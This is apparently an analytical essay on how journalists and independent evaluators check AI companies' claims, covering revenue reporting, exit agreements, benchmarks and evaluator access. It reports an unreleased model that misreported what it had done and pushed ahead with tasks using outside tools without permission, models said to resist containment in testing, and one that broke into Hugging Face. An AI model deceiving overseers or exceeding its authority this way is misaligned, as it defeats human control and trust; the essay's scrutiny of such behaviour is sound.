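Both results were much larger than anything Weil had described, and easier to trust because nobody had to take an executive's word for them. OpenAI had the exponent and the main Poincaré result proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Outside researchers had also re-proved the faster multiplication method, which OpenAI had published in October.

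Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a careful reporter who called three of them in November might have heard all three doubt a correct result. Asking independent experts is usually good practice, but an expert's hunch is weaker evidence than a proof, and a story that gave the two equal weight would have misled readers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects information with problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had produced the results, again with machine-checked proofs. One paper described a new attack, while the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but the difficulty was explaining what these theorems meant for people outside the field.

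The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. The difference can be enormous and still leave a code safe in practice. Take a problem of size *n* = 1,024 and three invented running times:

- polynomial, *n*³ = 2^30, or about a billion steps
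- quasi-polynomial, *n*^(log₂ *n*) = 2^100, or about 10^30 steps
- exponential, 2^*n* = 2^1024 steps

Going from the last to the second would be a major theoretical advance, but 10^30 steps is still far too many to carry out. A cryptographic standard may also rely on a different version of the problem than the one the algorithm solves. So a reporter could correctly write that AI had found a much faster attack on lattice problems without telling readers whether their data was at risk.

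In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards built on lattices. The assessment is dated November, so it came out no later than the day the papers did, and the panel had presumably seen them beforehand. NIST, the US standards agency, responded quickly for such a technical question. On 3 December, three days after the papers came out, it said it had examined the results and remained confident in its standards.

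The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summed up the cryptographers' view in the headline *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The headline usefully corrects the "encryption-breaking" claim but is slightly too reassuring, because the panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems.

A second cryptography story the same week was harder to check. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster because of discoveries about systems already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries were unpublished, so outsiders had to take the officials at their word, whereas specialists could check Anthropic's proofs line by line. Britain's cybersecurity agency told The Record that the discoveries had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers, but a reader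 skimming both stories could easily have merged them into a single alarming one.

### How OpenAI's revenue became $70 billion

Technology companies often report annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Analysts think this measure is sometimes misleading. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so investors badly wanted to compare them.

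On 3 September, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned that the two companies' figures weren't comparable. Both sell some of their AI through cloud companies such as Amazon. If a customer pays $100 that way, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain sales. OpenAI said at the time that it was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue.

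Less than four weeks later, on 29 September, Axios published a scoop, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026). It cited "sources familiar with the financials" for a figure of almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July, and compared this with Anthropic's roughly $65 billion in July. Its only stated caveat was that Axios couldn't immediately learn about OpenAI's expenses. It didn't mention the accounting difference that Axios had explained at the beginning of the month.

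The figure spread quickly to Reuters and other outlets. The Next Web published it on 1 October, citing Axios, as Dina (2026) later acknowledged in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Several reports of the same number look like confirmation to a reader, even if they go back to one conversation.

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, well below the $70 billion first reported nine days earlier. That afternoon Axios named itself among the outlets that had published the higher figure (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It said someone had tried to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method because investors wanted a direct comparison. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much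 lower*, described the fall in AI stocks that followed the news.

Reporters then disagreed about where the figure came from. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's own investors. A person familiar with the documents told CNN that it hadn't come from OpenAI. But a Reuters story published by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* said OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Information traced it to a single unnamed investor, who had estimated it after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, so the correction has the same weakness as the original story.

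Some arithmetic would have raised doubts on the day of the scoop. If revenue had grown 70% to reach $70 billion, it must have started July at about

$70 billion / 1.7 = $41 billion.

But Bloomberg and The Information had reported that it passed $40 billion only in mid-August. For both reports to be right, OpenAI's revenue would have had to stay flat for about six weeks and then grow by roughly 75% in the next six. That is possible for an AI company, but unusual enough to justify more checking. The corrected figure gives about $29 billion ($50 billion / 1.7) for the end of June, which is much closer to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion a year.

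A person with knowledge of the mid-August figure told The Information that it included money OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, even though that arrangement had ended around April. The unnamed investor may have applied Friar's 70% growth to this older, broader base, since 1.7 × $40 billion is $68 billion. This is a guess, but it would explain the figure without anyone having lied.

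The official explanation, that somebody added partners' sales, doesn't obviously account for a $20 billion gap. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, by Reuters' analysis. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, and all its revenue came through them, adding that share back would raise $50 billion to only about $60 billion ($50 billion / 0.84). To reach $70 billion, some partners would have to keep far more than 16%, or the estimate would have to include sales from which OpenAI recorded no revenue. The second is quite possible given the change in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

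OpenAI could have cleared up the confusion at any point, but it did not dispute the earlier figures, according to The Information, and did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the new one. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that the figure was still about $50 billion as of late November. OpenAI, however, said it was "rapidly growing".

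A figure defined in an investor presentation appeared in a headline without its definition, and the people who had supplied it remained anonymous. Investors hoping to sell shares at a good price also had an interest in a large figure, and readers couldn't take that into account without knowing that investors were involved. This was not a clear failure of access journalism. Axios evidently had the necessary expertise, and nothing published shows that OpenAI gave Axios the figure or that Axios softened anything to keep a source.

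### Counting fixes in a public list

A public record lets a reporter avoid most of these problems. Anthropic keeps a list of software flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck, a security firm that sells information about such flaws, counted 217 on the list marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine reported the count under the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

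The share marked as fixed is 217 / (217 + 4,866), or 4.3%. Anyone could repeat the calculation, it required no interviews, and Anthropic couldn't plausibly dispute the numbers because it had published them. A reporter could have used the same list to write a triumphant story about the more than 5,000 flaws found.

The reason for the low share is less certain. Many of the flaws may be recent, and maintainers, often volunteers, need time to repair them. If only 1,000 of the flaws had been with maintainers for three months, and all the fixes came from that group, the rate among those older reports would be about 22%. Some maintainers may also have repaired a flaw without anyone updating the list. VulnCheck's count supports the claim that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them, but not the conclusion a hostile reader might draw from the headline, that the AI's findings were false. The phrase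 "delivers few fixes" also blames Anthropic for work that largely belongs to others.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, resigned in May 2024, and people wondered why so few former employees gave their reasons for leaving. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, explained much of this on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the agreement that departing staff had to sign. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from discussing the agreement itself. Staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned.

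One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said publicly that he gave up his shares rather than sign the agreement. Outsiders had only hints like that to suggest it existed. A reporter could have interviewed OpenAI's leaders for months, or tested every model it had released, without finding out about the agreement.

Sam Altman responded the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. The denial was narrower than it may have sounded, because a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. On 22 May, Piper published a second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. It described company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. His signature makes his claim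 that he hadn't known look much weaker, though it doesn't prove he had read or remembered the clause. Readers could compare his claim with the documents only because someone had leaked them.

OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of the first article and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a staff member at the Tarbell Center, uses the episode to show how an investigation can hold a company to account. A company can change a contract much faster than it can retrain a model, so other investigations are unlikely to bring results as quickly.

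The case also qualifies the idea that companies have little control over former staff. OpenAI couldn't punish people who had left by withholding interviews, but it could threaten them with the loss of something more valuable. While those terms were in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had nothing to say. Reporters who relied on ordinary interviews would have had no way of knowing this.

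### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On the evening of 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal published *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had abandoned the release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Zeff in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

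Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision to other outlets within hours. This settled the central claim the same day, but not the test results behind it.

This is one of the better cases for granted access. A reporter looking only at released products could not have discovered that an unreleased model was deceptive. The details were also unflattering enough to be fairly credible, since companies seldom volunteer that a product misled its users. But such a disclosure can also benefit a company by making it look cautious. Zeff noted that the model was more capable than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone, so readers also heard that OpenAI had a powerful model it hadn't released. OpenAI might have had commercial reasons to wait, too. No evidence of any has emerged, but an interview with the head of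 safety is unlikely to reveal them.

An earlier delay shows why such stories need a follow-up. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to commit to slowing a model's release because of its hacking abilities. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government about the delay. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the story. Because OpenAI had never announced a release date, outsiders could not tell whether the delay had lasted months, weeks or hardly any time.

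The shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). A reporter who had covered the September decision could then ask OpenAI for the new model's results on the same two tests. Readers can't tell from the original story whether OpenAI had fixed the deception or had merely found the new model's level of deception acceptable.

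### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

Two months after that interview, people inside the companies described a wider problem, this time anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, a summary of the Axios report, Faisal (2026) wrote that the sources described models that were in some cases impossible to contain or control even during internal testing. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products based on them, or stop training more powerful ones.

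The story makes two claims that need different evidence, and one is that many employees hold this view. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and they make it very unlikely that Axios had found only a couple of malcontents. But they can't establish how common the view is among the thousands of people at the two companies, particularly as the most worried are also the most likely to speak. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes Axios as calling the two dozen "sources familiar with the internal debates", so some may not have been employees.

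The published record doesn't settle the other claim, that these employees are right. One version of the Axios headline was "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release", and a hurried reader could take the words after the colon as established fact. But the story itself described a debate, in which some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

The companies' replies didn't contradict the story's main point. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had confirmed on the record, is consistent with what the sources described. But it corroborates the story only in part, because saying that one model narrowly missed a standard is a much weaker claim than saying that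 nobody can control a class of models.

These insiders want their company to stop training its best models, which would seriously harm it. They are therefore less likely to be advertising the company than an executive or a press officer would be, even though "too powerful to release" is a flattering description. They could still be mistaken, and outsiders can't tell without examining the models.

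### Which claims failed, and which nobody could test

| Claim | First report and its source | What outsiders could check that day | How it held up | Time to correction or confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | OpenAI staff, in public posts | Whether the problems were really unsolved, by asking Bloom | False; it had found published solutions | Same weekend |
| The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | OpenAI, with a proof | The machine-checked proof | True | Checked on publication |
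| Claude found a new attack on lattice problems | Anthropic, with proofs | The proofs and a panel's assessment | True, but it doesn't break the US standards | Three days or less |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion | Axios, from unnamed people | Whether it fitted earlier figures | About $50 billion | Nine days |
| Only 217 of Anthropic's listed flaws were marked fixed | VulnCheck, from a public list | The whole count | Correct, but with more than one explanation | No correction needed |
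| OpenAI's exit terms threatened staff shares | Vox, from insiders and documents | Almost nothing without the documents | True | Altman admitted the provision the next day |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | The Wall Street Journal, from granted access | OpenAI's confirmation, but not the tests | The decision was real; the results remain unseen | Same day for the decision |
| Many staff doubt that the strongest models can be released | Axios, from more than two dozen unnamed sources | The companies' replies | Unsettled | None by early December |

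The two false claims both made OpenAI look better than it was, though with only two, that could be chance. In both, someone repeated a term without the definition it depended on. "Open" meant that Bloom knew of no solution, and "revenue" meant one thing at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. Many outlets made the same kind of mistake in September when they compared two ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. There is no evidence that a reporter in any of these cases withheld the truth to please a company. A reporter could have caught each mistake by asking exactly what the word or number covered.

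Outsiders settled claims quickly when the evidence came with the announcement or when someone outside the company already held it. The proofs are the clearest example. Bloom's list also let outsiders check claims about the Erdős problems, and Anthropic's list of flaws let VulnCheck check the company's claims. Whether the sources were friendly made little difference in these cases. Anthropic supplied the lattice papers itself, and they held up because specialists could check them without trusting Anthropic.

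Insiders mattered most to reporting on how the companies were run. Only they could reveal the exit agreements, and many came forward about the unreleased models. Piper had documents with fixed wording, so Altman had to admit the provision at once, while Axios had insiders' judgements about systems that outsiders can't see. Those judgements can't substitute for test results, however many people are interviewed.

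A short correction time can also mislead. The Erdős claim was easy to check, so it was discredited in a weekend, and that speed makes it look like the worst failure in the table. OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Astra has never been corrected. It may be entirely accurate, but nobody outside the company was in a position to correct it. Published corrections would therefore show many mistakes about benchmarks and revenue and hardly any about internal safety tests, even if reporters made more mistakes about safety. Independent evaluators with access to a model could narrow this gap, depending on how much the company lets them see.

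Cases where reporters wrongly doubted a claim are harder to put in a table, because they usually take the form of a brief dismissal or no story at all. The Tarbell essay complained that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A commenter replied that scepticism was legitimate and that the articles the essay criticised had given evidence for their views. The essay's author largely agreed, but still thought that most coverage defaulted to either "full embrace of AI companies' claims or blanket skepticism". Another commenter was more specific, saying that writers of both kinds often gave no reasons for their position.

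People who mocked Weil in October 2025 were right about the ten problems, but those who took the episode as proof that AI couldn't do original mathematics were wrong, and by late 2026 badly wrong. Outlets that left readers with that impression are unlikely to publish corrections, because they never printed a false sentence. By contrast, OpenAI's inflated revenue figure made headlines when it fell. Overstatements about AI are therefore easier to find afterwards than understatements, so a collection of well-known blunders will tend to make the press look more credulous than it was.

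## Independent evaluators as a check on company claims

A reporter who can't test a company's claim herself can ask an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the company's models or checks its claims. An executive who dislikes her last story can't stop the evaluator from answering her questions. On the day of the Astra launch, ARC Prize gave reporters a score that didn't come from OpenAI, and a panel of cryptographers provided a similar outside check on Anthropic's lattice papers.

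Evaluators could also make reporters more willing to publish critical stories. In the earlier worked example, if evaluators' reports replaced half of what a reporter gets from a company, her expected loss from a critical story would fall from 15 units to 7.5. But a report that comes out a month after a launch replaces very little, and the evaluator may depend on the company as much as the reporter does.

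### Four grades of access

An evaluator's access limits what it can establish. Anyone can use the public product. A developer interface, or API, lets a program send a model thousands of requests for a fee. Some evaluators also get a model before its release, and a few see internal records such as training data and monitoring logs.

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
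| Public product | Whether the model does what the company says for ordinary users, and refuses what it should refuse | Anything that needs thousands of repeated tests |
| Developer interface | Benchmark scores, under settings the evaluator chooses | How the company trained the model, or how it behaves without safeguards |
| Pre-release model | Dangerous abilities before the public has them, sometimes with safeguards turned down | What happened earlier in training, or how staff use the model |
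| Internal records | Claims about training, monitoring and past incidents | Anything the company holds back |

Independent evaluators can check most capability claims about a released model through a developer interface, but that access is not enough to check safety claims that rest on a company's own records, such as OpenAI's simulation with Astra.

Even a pre-release test comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still experimental, so no test of a finished product could have caught it. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest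 in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work and offers monitoring software, but the Hugging Face example is hard to rebut.

Companies also use models that outsiders can't buy. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from the evaluator METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models scored an average of about five points higher on a capability index. An evaluator with access only to the developer interface would have been testing the weaker models.

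Internal records help with this, but readers seldom see them. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on such evidence. Readers still have to trust METR on those conclusions, but unlike Anthropic, METR doesn't sell the model.

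### Who funds the evaluators and what they can publish

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a large amount of free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors had committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once listed its willingness to accept limited donations from individual employees of AI companies as one of its conflicting incentives. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

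METR has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In October 2026 it began working much more closely with Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

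The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. Companies let it test models early by agreement, but it has no power to demand access. It publishes some of its findings but withholds details that would help attackers or that companies consider confidential, so reporters may learn of a test mainly from the company. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes. It also said that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

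The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It also relies on government money and voluntary agreements. In 2024 it published joint reports with the British institute on early tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose agreement it didn't need because anyone could download the models. The institute is independent of AI companies but not of the administration, which can change its name, priorities and leadership. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the institute was about to get a new director.

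Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. It tests most models through developer interfaces and publishes the results. It has received most of its money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, but also does paid work. It lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

Artificial Analysis is a commercial firm that sells data and benchmarking to businesses, including AI companies. It can buy access to a released model like any other customer and publish scores without anyone's approval. It sometimes accepts early access, as it did from xAI for Grok 4 in 2025.

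These bodies have financial ties to one another. The UK institute helps fund METR, and both METR and the British government have been clients of Epoch AI. A reporter who quotes two of them in agreement shouldn't assume they are independent of each other.

### How often models guess

One test from Artificial Analysis shows how much an evaluator can do without a company's help. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from business to science. A model can answer a question or decline to. The "hallucination rate" measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one:

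hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are large differences in something users care about, and a reporter could publish them without asking any of the three companies for an interview.

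She would still have to explain them properly. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 24/40, or 60%, although only 24% of its responses are wrong. Another model gets 40 right and 6 wrong and declines 54, for a rate of 6/60, or 10%. The test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 36 for the first model and 34 for the second, so the two are nearly equal by that measure. A model that knows very little can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed around the time of GPT-6 Astra was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

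A company could also train its model on the test questions if it got hold of them. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared 86 models on the two sets in October 2026, the scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and models did 0.2 points worse on average on the public questions. If companies had been training on the public questions, their models should have done better on them. The October version also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A reporter who compared a September score with a November one could therefore mistake the change in the test for a decline in the model.

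News sites readily use these results. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025) reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, had listed only three such models, probably because Gemini 3 Pro had not yet come out.

The test measures what a model can recall without searching the web, so people who let a chatbot search may see fewer errors. Reporters also can't use it to learn whether the model would deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon.

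### Short tests and publication terms

To answer those questions, evaluators usually need something from the company, such as time with an unreleased model. In 2025 METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have improved the models' measured performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In its survey answers on o3, OpenAI said it had given assessors both early versions and the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, because evaluators can receive those versions and still have little time to test them.

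A short test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but finding nothing dangerous in a short test is poor evidence that the model can't. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of every 1,000. An evaluator that runs 500 tasks has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no misbehaviour, and one that runs 5,000 has about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000). A reporter who writes that outside testers "found no problems" should also say how much testing those testers did.

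METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was similarly limited at first, to two days on OpenAI's premises. The first data had gaps, so OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice to look at more data and run further experiments. That was reasonable, but it was up to OpenAI whether they came back.

Companies also review some reports before publication. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of its downloadable gpt-oss models. The review originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to describe how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. METR disclosed the change and said its conclusions were the same. Readers knew that something had been removed, but they lost evidence about whether OpenAI had followed the recommendation.

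Evaluators sometimes rely on a company's word, too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading. METR was sensible to ask, since only OpenAI knew the answers, but a journalist who cites METR as confirmation would be relying partly on OpenAI.

The newest agreements go further. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI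 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Those are better terms than most reporters get, since executives who talk on background rarely let a reporter publish a note about what they refused to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but considered them weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

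Evaluators that depend on companies for access have still criticised them. In October 2026 METR published a critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring after the company had given it deep access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the criticism evidently didn't stop the company from working with it again. But companies choose which evaluators to admit, and by the logic of Eraslan and Özertürk's model, the evaluator most useful to a company would be widely trusted and willing to withhold bad news. Nothing suggests that METR has withheld any, but readers would have trouble telling if it had.

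The terms matter less if the evaluators can't reach firm conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in talks to evaluate Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

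### Two benchmarks that companies influenced

A company can influence a benchmark before anyone runs it. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI promoted its o3 model by announcing a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. The same day, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, as Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* recounts. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about OpenAI's support.

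According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except a holdout set that Epoch AI keeps back for checking. The terms also let Epoch AI test any model and publish the results. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. In replies to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a binding written promise would carry more legal risk for OpenAI than a "fuzzy verbal agreement". The commenter was also surprised that the contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the funding sooner.

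None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and treat companies equally. Its right to publish proved useful in April 2025, when it tested the released version of o3 and the model scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's December test. The gap had possible innocent explanations, including a different version of the model, more computing time in OpenAI's test and a different selection of problems, but the result still mattered to anyone who had bought o3 because of the December score.

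The relationship between OpenAI and Epoch AI hasn't ended. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describing the end of one era and the start of another. He may well be right, but a reporter who repeats the quotation as an outside opinion should mention that OpenAI chose it and has been a client of his employer.

Chatbot Arena had a different problem. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. The companies don't write the questions or count the votes, and reporters often cited the ranking as a neutral measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models from 42 providers, using data on about two million of these comparisons.

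"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so choosing the best can also improve the product, but its score will still tend to be too high. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

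The same companies also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with a lot of this data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model better at anything else.

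Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competed on the leaderboard and thought the site had treated its model unfairly. They disclosed this, and as a competitor, Cohere had good reason to look for the problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a wider concern about evaluators that hide part of their methods, and discusses both Chatbot Arena and Scale AI, which keeps its test questions private. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train on the questions, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

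### Credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage bonds. A bank could show a planned bond to several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable opinion, much as Meta could choose among 27 scores. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those securities were later downgraded.

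The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch a few years earlier. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit.

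The comparison with credit rating agencies fits xAI's payments to Epoch AI fairly well. It fits METR less well, because METR takes no fees and so doesn't lose a sale when it publishes an unfavourable report. METR could still lose the access it needs to do its work. The rating agencies also had protection that AI evaluators lack. Many investors' rules required them to hold highly rated bonds, so banks had to get a rating from someone. An AI company can usually release a model without any outside report.

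Bad credit ratings also came to light when borrowers stopped paying. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a company's account of its safeguards, nothing may expose the mistake for years. But an evaluator can explain what it didn't test, which a rating of a few letters couldn't do. Readers lose that advantage if reporters reduce a long report to "passed".

### When outsiders estimate wrongly

Evaluators with no access avoid these pressures but have to guess more. AI companies seldom reveal how much computing they use to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

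Inferring a model's training compute from its performance can produce an overestimate. Suppose a model performs as though its developer had used 3 × 10^26 operations with last year's methods. If the methods have since become three times as efficient, the true figure is 10^26. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would make this mistake more likely for Claude than for other models.

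Some outsiders may have been right about particular models, because Kaplan's statement covers a group of models and doesn't give a figure for each. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

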